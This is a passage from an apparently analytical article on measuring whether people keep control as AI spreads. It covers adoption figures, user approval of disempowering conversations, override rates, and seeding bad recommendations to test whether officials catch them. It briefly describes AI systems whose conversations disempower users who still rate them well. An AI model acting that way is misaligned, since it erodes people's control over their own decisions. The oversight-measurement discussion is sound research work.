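Adoption figures don't show who is in control, as the example of AI-written code showed. The two AIs on the board have 40 per cent of the votes whether they follow the human majority or oppose it. People may even adopt AI because it gives them more control, as the title of *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026) suggests. Boudreaux says AI has increased his agency in many ways, because he can now build apps and simulations. But he writes down his own ideas before asking a model anything, because he worries he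 will tend to accept whatever it gives him.

The forum post suggests combining adoption figures with interviews, and asking people whether they feel disempowered. That would help, but people may enjoy conversations that reduce their control. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations that had moderate or severe potential to disempower them.

The post also suggests testing whether people can predict important features of a system's behaviour. For instance, residents who can't tell how a planning system would respond to a request for a crossing will find it hard to get one, even if the system responds to every request.

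Boudreaux proposes tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision an AI may make. RAND is also developing "agency audits" to assess how new models might affect human decision-making.

Override rates are easy to collect but hard to interpret. Suppose officials in two offices each override 1 per cent of an AI's recommendations. In the first office, the AI is wrong 1 per cent of the time and officials catch every mistake. In the second, it is wrong 10 per cent of the time and they catch one mistake in ten. To tell the offices apart, researchers could send officials recommendations they ought to reject, as the post recommends. Officials in the first office would catch nearly all of them, and those in the second would approve about nine in ten. A reply points out that this test could still miss institutional failures, such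 as an office that spots a mistake but responds too slowly, or does nothing because it fears liability.
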